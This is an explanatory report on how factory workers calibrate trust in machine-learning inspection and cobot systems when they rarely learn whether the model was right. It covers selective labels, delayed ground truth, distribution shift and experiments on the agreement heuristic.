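# Trust calibration in human-robot collaboration when operators get no feedback on machine-learning performance

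## The robot cell, the model's decisions and the meaning of calibrated trust

In industrial human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a workspace for at least part of a job. The robot is usually a collaborative robot (cobot), an arm that moves more slowly and lifts less than a conventional industrial robot and has rounded surfaces and sensors that detect contact or a nearby person. Some of its actions now depend on machine learning (ML), in which programs derive their rules from examples, such as thousands of photographs of cracked and intact parts. The worker has to decide how far to rely on these programs. Trust calibration is both the match between the worker's trust in the system and what the system can do, and the process of reaching that match. The process would be fairly simple if workers learned after each decision whether the model had been right, but in production they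 often do not, because the right answer is discovered late, somewhere else or never.

Yearly cobot installations rose from 11,000 in 2017 to 55,000 in 2022, according to *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey by researchers at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal. Cobots help to fit car doors and hoods, tend machines, pack goods and inspect automotive touchscreens. The median payload across 180 models in the survey's data is only 5.5 kg.

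### One work cycle

In one example, a robot hands metal castings to a worker, who assembles them into a product. A cycle begins when a casting arrives on a conveyor. A camera photographs it, and a model classifies the image as a sound or a defective part. Another model picks the spot where the gripper should close, which is hard when shiny parts lie at odd angles. The robot arm lifts the casting and carries it towards the worker. On the way, a movement-prediction model may estimate where the worker's arm will be a moment later, so that the robot can avoid it. The worker may raise a palm to make the robot wait, and a gesture model has to distinguish that signal from a reach for a screwdriver. Throughout the cycle, sensors check whether a person is close to the robot arm, sometimes with the help of a model that detects people in camera images. The cycle ends when the worker fits the casting.

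An ML decision is any model output that the robot or the worker acts on. The ground truth is the correct answer that the decision can be scored against. Performance feedback is information, based on ground truth, about whether decisions were right, either case by case or as an overall rate. Some errors are much easier to notice than others. After a bad grasp, the robot usually drops the part in plain view. A silent error is one the worker has no way to notice, such as when the camera passes a casting that has a pore under its surface but looks like any other.

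Some numbers make the inspection step concrete. They are illustrative and describe no real factory. The camera model passes or flags 1,000 castings a shift, of which 2% are defective. It catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound parts. The robot presents the passed parts to the worker for assembly, and the worker rechecks the flagged ones. An average shift then looks like this:

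| | Camera passes | Camera flags | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound castings | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Defective castings | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The 2 defective castings that get through are misses, and the 49 sound ones that the camera flags are false alarms. Although the camera flags only one sound casting in twenty, 73% of its flags are false. Only about one in 466 passed castings is defective. The camera is right on 949 castings out of 1,000, but a useless camera that passed everything would be right on 980, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far anyone should rely on the camera.

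A set procedure determines what happens to a flagged part, but the worker decides whether to fit a passed casting straight away or turn it over and inspect it first.

### Task decisions and safety functions

Judging whether a casting is sound and choosing a grasp are task decisions. Errors in these decisions lead to scrap, rework or a product that fails later. A safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close, is a machine function whose failure immediately increases the risk of injury. The same algorithm can serve either purpose. A movement prediction serves the task when it helps the robot choose a smoother path. If the arm's emergency stop depended on that prediction, it would be part of a safety function and would have to meet much stricter requirements under machinery standards.

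Cobots protect people mainly by simpler means than ML: low speed, rounded shapes, and monitoring of force and torque. Kube and colleagues still list real-time hazard detection and continuous safe operation among the problems that need further work. ML has advanced much further in task decisions than in safety, though unevenly.

Inspection is an established use of machine learning. In *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) write that algorithms can now handle quality control and product inspection, which used to rely heavily on manual work. They also warn that a model trained on data from one machine, line or factory often performs poorly on another. The usual reason is distribution shift, a change in parts, lighting, people or conditions that makes production data differ from the training data. A detection rate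 that a supplier measured at another plant is therefore weak evidence of how well the camera on this line performs.

Developers train robotic foundation models, a newer type of model, on broad and varied data so that one model can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra engineering. A prominent type, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs the robot's movements. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 foundation models that can manipulate objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, for a total of 48,276 judgements. A language model helped make these judgements under deliberately conservative rules, and the researchers validated the results against expert judgements. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in one narrow area. Demonstrations often took place in laboratories, on table-tops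 or in kitchens.

Companies took such robots into working factories during 2026. Siemens (2026) announced in April that a humanoid robot, the HMND 01 Alpha, had been tested at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. By late November the company was developing robots that use foundation models to unpack deliveries of component reels, as Daws reported in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (2026). Siemens moves about 5.3 million reels a year in some 600,000 packages, according to *Physical AI automatisiert unberechenbare Wareneingänge bei Siemens* in the German trade magazine ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS.

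The most specific factory figure, a 96% success rate, comes from a trial that accompanied the release of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, described in a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google DeepMind released the model on November 10, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In the trial, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sequenced containers. One model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

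DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts it included or how fast the line moved. The 96% success rate is much less certain if there were few attempts. If the robots succeeded in 24 attempts out of 25, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 80% and almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000, it would lie between about 95% and 97%. Even if the true rate is 96%, the robots fail about once every 25 attempts, and somebody on the line has to notice and correct each failure.

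Unfamiliar surroundings are harder for robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) says the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them, compared with 9% for a model without the company's dataset of human behaviour. These results can't be compared directly with factory results because the settings and tasks differ.

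All these success rates measure task performance. DeepMind also published a safety result alongside its model, from a test of whether a model resists harmful instructions disguised as normal requests. 凤凰网 reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from the one in the factory trial, resisted 99.5% of them. This test doesn't measure whether a robot arm stops when a person's hand is in its way.

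### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for the worker's side of the cell. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. Lee and See link the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the casting cell, the worker believes that the camera seldom misses a crack, feels comfortable with it, intends to fit passed parts without inspecting them, and does so.

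Other researchers define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two papers that the field cites most often for a definition of trust, reconciles the two views by proposing that people form this intention by weighing their attitude of trust against the risk they perceive. For example, a worker whose opinion of the camera stays the same might pass castings for garden furniture unchecked but inspect castings for brakes.

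Workers over-rely on a system when they accept decisions they should have checked or rejected, and under-rely on it when they check or reject decisions they should have accepted. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation called these misuse and disuse. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

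Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they often trace the problem to designers who balance false alarms against omissions without considering how rare the condition is. For example, when only 20 of 1,000 parts are defective, even a 5% false-alarm rate makes the casting camera trigger 49 pointless rechecks a shift for 18 useful ones.

Calibration concerns trust as an attitude. In Lee and See's terms, trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. A worker's trust can be about right on average but wrong in the cases that matter, so Lee and See add two further properties. One is resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a dirty lens cuts the camera's detection rate from 90% to 60%. Misses rise from 2 a shift to 8, but flags fall only from 67 to 61. A worker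 whose trust hardly changes has poor resolution, though overlooking a drop of six flags is understandable.

The other property is specificity, which can be functional or temporal. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to a particular function, so that a worker trusts the gripper without also trusting the inspection model. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's performance from moment to moment. Functional specificity may be especially hard to maintain beside a robot. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) note in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* that trust in robots that share a person's space depends more on safety than trust in other automation does. A worker who sees the arm always stop smoothly could therefore trust the camera more than its performance warrants.

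Lee and See also divide the information that can support trust into three kinds. Performance information covers what the automation does and how reliably it has done it, process information covers how it works, and purpose information covers what its designers built it for. People use each kind to make inferences about the others. A worker without performance feedback has to rely on process and purpose information, and on what little performance they can see.

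Overtrust and undertrust cause different problems. Overtrust leads people to leave a machine unattended for too long, while undertrust makes them spend time supervising it that they need for other tasks, according to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019). In shared-space work, Hopko and colleagues also link overtrust to inattention to the robot, neglect of its maintenance and use beyond its capabilities, and undertrust to discomfort and outright rejection. Their review covers 61 experiments, of which 20 measured trust, the most frequently measured human factor. The typical study had only about 21 participants, and only 13 of the 61 papers stated what experience participants had with cobots, so there is less evidence on experienced operators than the number of studies suggests.

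### Why trust and reliance can part

Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when that gives the better expected result, and not otherwise. Well-calibrated trust helps but does not guarantee it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automated system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators' workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it.

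*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three mistakes that lead workers to choose wrongly between machine and manual work. A worker may not realise there is a choice, for instance that the rules allow anyone to pull a passed casting for a second look. A worker may misjudge how well the camera or the naked eye performs. Or a worker may know that a check would be worthwhile and skip it anyway. Better calibration corrects the second mistake but does little for the other two.

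Workers sometimes have no choice about relying on automation. If a factory forbade workers to pull castings that the camera had passed, a worker who distrusted the camera would still have to fit them. Parasuraman and Riley call it abuse when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. By this definition, the fault lies with the designers and managers, and their abuse can lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation.

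The pace of work in the casting cell can force workers to rely on the camera even when no written rule requires it. A thousand castings in an eight-hour shift leave less than 29 seconds for each. A worker who suspects that the camera misses pores may still fit every passed part, because inspecting each one properly would stop the line. A manager who counted accepted parts would find complete reliance and might mistake it for confidence in the camera. A questionnaire would reveal the distrust, but changing the worker's opinion of the camera would not change which castings go into the product unless the worker also had time to check them and permission to act on the result.

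## Why production rarely shows whether the model was right

Even a worker with the time and authority to pull suspect castings needs to know how often the camera is wrong. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give three reasons why a model's users may never find out: its designers may not communicate its performance, the outcome may take a long time to appear, or the decision may make the outcome impossible to observe. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never learns how that student would have done. In factories, some tests also cost too much or destroy the part, many errors are too rare for one person to notice, and a final result often mixes the work of several stations.

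Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, express the availability of ground truth as a simple rule. The correct answer for item k is usable at time t only if

k + Δ_k ≤ t and A_k = 1.

Here k also stands for the moment of the model's decision, Δ_k is the delay before the answer is known, and A_k is 1 if anyone ever establishes the answer and 0 otherwise. When the camera flags a casting, the worker rechecks it within a few minutes, so A_k is 1 and Δ_k is short. When the camera passes a casting, A_k is usually 0. If the product later fails and someone learns the answer that way, A_k is 1, but Δ_k can be months.

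### Answers that arrive late

A pore that the camera misses may show up in a leak test further down the production line, at a customer's plant, or on the road a year later. By then the worker will have handled about 200,000 other castings.

Delays also occur inside a single factory. On the circuit-board line in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), an operator judges every solder pin that an optical inspection machine has flagged. A second operator then uses a microscope to check the pins judged bad, and may find no defect. The first operator's verdict on the machine can therefore be corrected later by someone else. Pins that the first operator judged good don't go under the microscope, so a wrong "good" may never be corrected.

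Few published figures show how long defects take to surface at customers' plants, and the clearest example of how delay affects monitoring comes from another field. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used mental-health data, with 300 new cases a day and an alarm that went off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, dropped by more than 5%. When the correct answers came a week late, the alarm lagged by several of the simulation's steps, each 1.7 days long. When they came a month late, the alarm never went off during the 33-day simulation. This is partly because a month's delay leaves hardly any answers to work with in 33 days, but a factory that waits a month for complaints has the same problem. Suppose the camera's lens gets dirty, its detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, and complaints take a month to arrive. In the 20 shifts before the first complaint,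 200 defective castings would go into products instead of the usual 40.

Late answers also arrive unevenly, because a complaint confirms that a casting was defective, but months without a complaint do not confirm that a casting was sound. Prati and de Faria point out that the answers available at any moment then over-represent whichever outcome gets confirmed first. A display of recent accuracy can also run out of evidence. If it covers the last 30 days and answers take 60, every case drops out of the display before its answer arrives, leaving only the model's own estimate of its performance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns automated risk decisions, describes the wait for answers as the time when a change in the data is most likely to go undetected.

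### Tests that cost too much

Cutting a casting open shows its pores but destroys it. X-raying it does no damage but takes time and equipment, so a plant that makes 1,000 castings a shift may X-ray only a few.

Car plants do not routinely certify spot welds as good or bad. Each car body has a large number of them, and ultrasonic tests are expensive, slow and unable to cover every weld, according to *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* (2024). The line does record the electrical resistance curve of each weld, at practically no cost. If a model judges welds from these curves, the plant therefore has the correct answer for very few of them.

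Fast production has a similar effect even where a visual check would be enough to show whether the model was right. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) reports that carpet inspectors can examine only a fraction of the surface when the line runs fast. The project's planners expected new weaving machines to raise output without any increase in inspection capacity. Research collections have the same gap. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) report in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that people have labelled only 21% of the 811,457 maps in a standard set of semiconductor wafer maps, which show where the faulty chips lie on each silicon disc.

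### Only the flagged parts get checked

Even when a test is cheap, a plant that tests only the parts the model flags doesn't learn whether the model was right about the rest. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, so the observed cases are not a random sample. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the problem while consulting on small loans, where the data showed whether approved borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in health care, social policy, finance,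 wildlife conservation and content moderation. The list doesn't include manufacturing, but it isn't meant to be complete.

In the bail and loan examples a person's decision hides the outcome. In the casting cell the camera's decision does, because a pass is what exempts a casting from the recheck:

| Camera's decision | Castings per shift | Does the worker learn the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags a defective casting | 18 | Yes |
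| Flags a sound casting (false alarm) | 49 | Yes |
| Passes a sound casting | 931 | No |
| Passes a defective casting (miss) | 2 | No |

To the worker, the camera appears to be wrong in 73% of its flags and never wrong in its passes. The worker could not infer its overall accuracy of 94.9% from either impression. The worker sees 49 of the camera's 51 errors, but not 931 of its 949 correct decisions or the two wrong passes, which do the most harm.

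A more cautious camera would look even worse to the worker. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, tested eight inspection models on production images with more than 20 types of real defect. When each model was set to miss only 2% of the defective parts, the best one cleared only about 28% of the good parts. A casting camera with that performance would raise about 706 false alarms a shift, and 97% of its flags would be wrong. It would let fewer defects through, but the false alarms would make it seem nearly useless to the worker.

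The recheck can also be wrong. Baitieva and colleagues cite older research in which human inspectors missed up to 25% of some defect types. A worker who overlooked a quarter of the 18 flagged defects would confirm 13 or 14 and wrongly record the rest as the camera's false alarms.

Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe the best-documented industrial case, from circuit-board inspection at Siemens. An optical inspection machine sends the boards it flags to a manual station and passes the rest. In their data, about 99% of the flagged solder pins were sound. To reduce the inspectors' work, engineers can add a second model that releases the boards whose flags are most likely to be false. Each release saves an inspection but also removes the only check on whether it was right. Pfab and Rothering note that monitoring the second model would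 require ground truth, while the business case for the model is "to no longer generate this ground truth".

### Why flags cannot reveal the miss rate

It is tempting to think that a worker who keeps a careful tally of flags could work out how many defects the camera misses. The tally contains too little information, because the number of confirmed defects is the product of two unknowns:

confirmed defects = defects present × detection rate.

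Suppose the average falls from 18 confirmed defects a shift to 10. The foundry may be making better castings, or the camera may be getting worse:

| Per 1,000 castings | Better castings | Worse camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects present | about 11 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Confirmed defects | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Missed defects | about 1 | 10 |

The worker sees the same thing whether the castings have improved or the camera has got worse, including the same number of false alarms. However, about one passed part in 850 is defective with better castings, compared with one in 94 with a worse camera. Even the fall in the count is hard to spot, because when the true average is 18, chance alone will move the count between roughly 10 and 26 in most shifts.

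D'Amour's account of selective labels shows how little the flags reveal about the detection rate. When some outcomes are unknown, the limits on a rate come from assuming that those cases all turned out well or all turned out badly. The range between the limits grows with the number of unknown cases. For the casting camera, the detection rate is 100% if all 933 passed castings are sound, and 18 out of 951, or 2%, if all of them are defective. The lower figure is unbelievable only because of other evidence, such as years of products that mostly worked. To narrow the range, someone has to check parts that the model has passed, as the inspectors of silicon sensors do in *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) when they view an extra 10% of the images classed as normal.

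### Errors that are rare or hard to trace

A conscientious worker might check 20 passed castings every shift. If 2 in 933 passed castings are defective, the chance of finding no defects in n castings is (1 − 2/933)^n, which falls to 5% at about 1,400 castings. The worker would need about 70 shifts to be fairly sure of finding one missed defect, even if every defect were obvious on inspection. By then the lens, the lighting or the alloy may have changed.

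Defects that come in bursts are harder still to learn from. Prati and de Faria looked at how often 60 consecutive cases contain no example of a class that makes up about 8% of the total. This happens less than 1% of the time if the examples arrive independently, but it happened 58% of the time in their simulation of bursty arrivals. If a foundry's pores come mainly from a few bad batches of metal, its workers could therefore go long stretches without any defects, during which a good camera and a bad one would pass the same parts.

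Even when failures are reported back, they may not show that the camera missed a defect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an end-of-line leak test rejects 12 products a shift, 2 because of pores the camera missed and 10 because of damaged seals or loose bolts. If the camera's misses doubled, rejects would rise to 14, well within the ordinary variation from shift to shift. A worker who sees only the total couldn't tell that the camera was missing more pores, and might reasonably suspect the bolts. Published measurements of this effect are hard to find, but the circuit-board data in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* give an idea of the records needed to trace a fault. They include solder paste measurements for nearly 6 million pins, along with the machine's label and the human operators' verdicts for the flagged pins. A casting cell would need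 something similar, with a serial number on every part and a stored camera decision to match it.

### Figures that operators never see

Sometimes a supplier or an engineer has measured the model's performance, but the operator never hears the result. How often this happens is poorly documented. Tan and Hoffmann, two researchers at the automation company ABB, write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch software off the first time it produces false output they cannot explain. A supplier who expects that reaction may say little about error rates for commercial reasons, although Tan and Hoffmann themselves recommend more transparency. Operators can only react this way to errors they notice, so a false alarm might lead them to switch off the casting camera, but a missed pore would not.

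Outsiders can seldom check whether the model was right either, because they often lack access to the data. Pfab and Rothering examined four earlier studies of models that reduce false alarms in circuit-board inspection and found that none had published its data or code. Non-disclosure agreements with the manufacturers prevented Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) from sharing the images of ice-lolly sticks and glass bottles used in *Trimming the Risk*.

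Showing operators the model's overall accuracy on a screen might not help much anyway. In Pfab and Rothering's test, a dummy model that called every flag false scored 99.2% and beat all but one of the trained models. An operator in the casting cell would need to know at least the detection rate and the share of passed parts that are defective, and the plant cannot calculate either from flags.

### How accuracy figures go out of date

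If operators hear any performance figure, it is likely to be the one engineers measured when they commissioned the system. That figure can mislead from the first day, because test sets often contain a far higher share of defects than production does. The F1 score, for example, is a common measure that combines precision with recall (the detection rate) and is high only if both are. The casting camera would score 92% on a test set in which half the castings are defective. On the line, where 2% are defective, it scores 41% because its false alarms outnumber its correct flags, even though its detection rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring those two rates separately, since accuracy, precision and F1 all change with the share of defects.

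Distribution shift can also make the model itself perform worse. Abbassi and colleagues followed two real inspection systems from development into on-site testing. The engineers aimed for an F1 score of 95% and required at least 90% before a trial on the line. The score of the model that checked the printing on ice-lolly sticks fell from 93.2% in development to 45.7% in production, and the bottle model's score fell from 93.3% to 76.6%. The production images, 356 of sticks and 455 of bottles, come from periods that the researchers selected because the models were doing badly, so the results show how far performance can fall but not how the models usually perform. About half the bottles and 42% of the sticks in the development sets were defective, so a different share of defects in production could account for part of the decline.

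Pfab and Rothering's replay of production data avoids this kind of selection. They divided their records in time order, developed models on the first half, and ran them on the second half in five consecutive slices, as if the models had gone into service. The target was to miss no more than 1% of the defects among the flagged items while removing at least 40% of the false alarms. Two models met both targets on average in a test on the first half. On the later slices, one missed 5% to 9% of the defects and the other 10% to 15%. Most of the increase in missed defects appeared in the first slice, so gradual ageing is not the main explanation. That earlier test had split the records at random, so the models had trained on examples from the same periods as the test items. Jia and colleagues guard against a related problem by keeping all wafers from one production lot together, either in training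 or in testing, because a random split would inflate the results.

Laboratory comparisons help show which changes matter. Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur and shadows to images and changed their colour and perspective, then measured how well eight models still ranked defective parts above sound ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. Scores fell by 17 to 42 percentage points, with one model dropping from 90.7% to 48.6%. In photographs of aircraft-engine blades, real changes of background, lighting and camera angle lowered the models' scores by 2 to 17 points. The artificial alterations may therefore be harsher than most changes in practice, though the two tests also used different parts.

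*SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore, a widely used inspection model, scores 99.1% on the field's standard benchmark and 71.0% on the engine blades, and cautions that the two sets differ in more than lighting and viewpoint. In that second experiment, Baitieva and colleagues measured 71.9% for PatchCore on the blades before any change of conditions and 70.3% after. For this model, most of the gap therefore seems to come from the harder task rather than the change in conditions. A plant that relied on the benchmark figure would be badly misinformed even if its lighting never changed. Differences between parts can also have a large effect. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), F1 scores reached 97.2% at best when training and test parts were similar, then fell and became more erratic as the parts grew less alike.

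There is little direct field evidence from 2025 and 2026. Pfab and Rothering replayed old records, and the other recent inspection results come from benchmarks. The recent work on label delay concerns mental health and risk decisions. *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection* used simulated images because real industrial images with drift were so hard to obtain. Nobody yet knows how much accuracy an ordinary inspection camera loses in its first year.

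A plant that wanted to update its own performance figure would need new labelled data, which Lee and colleagues note are often scarce at a new site. Because of the same shortage, Abbassi and colleagues propose a maintenance method that retrains the model at fixed intervals, during pauses in production. Retraining whenever performance dropped would require correct answers to detect the drop.

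## How people judge a model when they never learn the results

Workers who never see the correct answers still form opinions of the camera, mostly from what they can see themselves. They think it competent when it flags a casting with an obvious crack and useless when it passes one. The agreement heuristic is the habit of judging a model by how often it agrees with one's own confident judgements. Workers can use it to distinguish a good model from a bad one without outside answers, but it fails when they overlook the same flaws as the camera or can hardly see the flaws at all.

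### The arithmetic of agreement

Take decisions with two possible answers, such as "sound" and "defective". Let a be the model's accuracy and h the operator's. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the parts the operator gets wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

If the model is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, both are right on 72% of parts and both are wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. An operator who assumes they are always right will blame the model for every disagreement and put its accuracy at 74%. But the operator is wrong in 18 of every 26 disagreements. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that anyone who relies on raw agreement will underrate a good adviser unless they never make mistakes.

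| Operator's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 70% accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

Less accurate operators also find it harder to tell the two models apart. The difference in how often an operator agrees with each model is 20 percentage points for an operator who is always right, 4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses.

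Operators who knew their own accuracy could correct for it by turning the formula round:

a = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1).

If an operator's own accuracy, h, is 80% and the operator agrees with the model on 74% of parts, the formula gives the model's true accuracy of 90%. However, operators who get no feedback on the model seldom get any on their own judgments, so they may not know h. The division in the formula also magnifies chance variation. After 100 parts, an agreement rate of 74% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, which becomes 14 points in the estimate of the model's accuracy. The model could be anywhere from 76% accurate to nearly perfect.

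Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the model and the operator are both right 80% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every part, and the operator mistakes an 80% accurate model for a perfect one. This could easily happen in a factory whose own inspectors labelled the photographs used to train the model, because they would have labelled parts with flaws they habitually overlooked as "sound".

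Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people refine the heuristic by weighting each agreement or disagreement by how sure they were. If a worker is certain that a casting is cracked and the camera passes it, the camera is almost certainly wrong, but the same disagreement is weak evidence of an error if the worker is unsure. In the formula, counting only confident judgements raises h and brings agreement closer to the model's real accuracy. This works only if confident judgements are more accurate and the model does as well on difficult parts as on easy ones.

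### Equally accurate models, different amounts of agreement

Lu and Yin ran the first systematic test of whether people apply the heuristic to machine-learning models. American crowdworkers read 22 facts about a pair from a real speed date and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. A pilot with 315 people had identified the dates whose outcomes people felt confident predicting. These confident predictions were often wrong, which made the main experiment possible.

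In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 dates of this kind. The majority's answer was right on 14 and wrong on 6. Each participant worked with one of three models, all of which were right on 14 dates. The first model always gave the majority's answer, including its six mistakes. The second agreed with the majority on 14 dates, and the third agreed on 8. To reduce agreement without changing accuracy, the researchers changed the model's answers in pairs. They made it wrong on one date where the majority was right, and right on another where the majority was wrong.

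The model that agreed with people least often was therefore correct on all six dates that most people got wrong. A team that knew when to rely on it would have gained more from it than from the model that copied the majority, which could not correct any of the majority's errors.

Without learning any results, participants then made predictions about 10 more dates, chosen because people were unsure about them. All three models made identical predictions on these dates, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first 20. Lu and Yin measured how often final answers matched the model's, and how often people who had first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Both rates were higher among people whose model had agreed with them most than among those whose model had agreed least, by 0.34 and 0.49 standard deviations, which are small to moderate effects. People also rated the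 model that agreed with them most as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, and they followed it more even on dates where it was wrong.

In the second experiment, 466 new participants also saw the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates after completing them. This accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and the model had matched the majority on either 50% or 80% of the dates. This time accuracy clearly affected reliance, by 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations on the two measures, while agreement had no significant effect of its own. Among people whose model had scored 80%, those it had often contradicted relied on it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people may start to doubt themselves when they learn that a model they kept disagreeing with was right.

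People thus relied on a single accuracy figure instead of the heuristic, even though the figure came from only 20 cases. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right could have a long-run accuracy from about 56% to 94%. Lu and Yin warn that people who rely on such a figure may overlook useful evidence in their own agreements and disagreements with the model.

Real work mixes easy and hard cases, so the third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. All four models were 83% accurate across 12 dates and matched the majority on 8. They differed in whether the matches fell on confident or unsure judgements, and likewise for the mismatches. Participants got no feedback. If people had been confident when they agreed with the model, confident disagreements reduced their reliance on it by about 0.28 standard deviations compared with unsure ones. If they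 had been unsure when they agreed, their confidence when they disagreed made no significant difference.

That result suggests that a new worker who is unsure about most castings, and sees that the camera's verdicts usually match their own, may not be alarmed when it passes a casting they are certain is cracked. The evidence is weaker than in the first two experiments because Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most 8 dates. They did this because actual agreement with the models differed between the groups, but selecting people by their behaviour during the experiment partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

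### A study that found almost no effect on reliance

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, mostly failed to find a similar effect. Their 493 participants predicted whether real defendants would be rearrested within three years. In the first phase, the researchers made the algorithm match each participant's answer on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. In the second phase, people who had seen more agreement did not consistently rely on the algorithm more. When participants got no feedback, going from one match to five raised the rate of switching to the algorithm's answer by 9 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, and nine matches did not raise it further.

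Differences between the two studies could explain this. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were unsure, and agreement with a guess is poor evidence that a model is accurate. Fogliato and colleagues also showed participants the algorithm's estimated probabilities and told them that these were well calibrated. In effect, participants started with some performance information, which made agreement matter less in Lu and Yin's second experiment. Fogliato and colleagues may also have missed small effects, since they excluded 369 of their 862 recruits for failing attention checks.

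Agreement had a clearer effect on people's confidence in their own predictions. Without feedback, people whose answers the algorithm had matched five times rather than once were more confident by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. With feedback, the researchers detected no such effect. A worker might similarly take a camera's agreement as proof that their own visual judgment is good. If that worker then gave more weight to later agreements, their confidence in both their judgment and the camera could grow without new evidence about either.

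### How people told good advisers from bad

Psychologists had studied the same problem with human advisers, with more encouraging results. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, that they form a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported that Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could judge advisers to some extent without being told the right answers, and tried to work out why their own participants could not.

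The advice in Yaniv and Kleinberger's task contained unusually helpful cues about the adviser's quality. People estimated the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and advisers gave a best guess with a range. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began. A guess of 1778 fits what many people half remember, so it raises the adviser's standing even though nobody confirms it. Operators can learn much less from a camera that only passes or flags a casting, because its output doesn't show how wrong it is. It gives the same pass whether it narrowly missed a pore or had no chance of seeing it.

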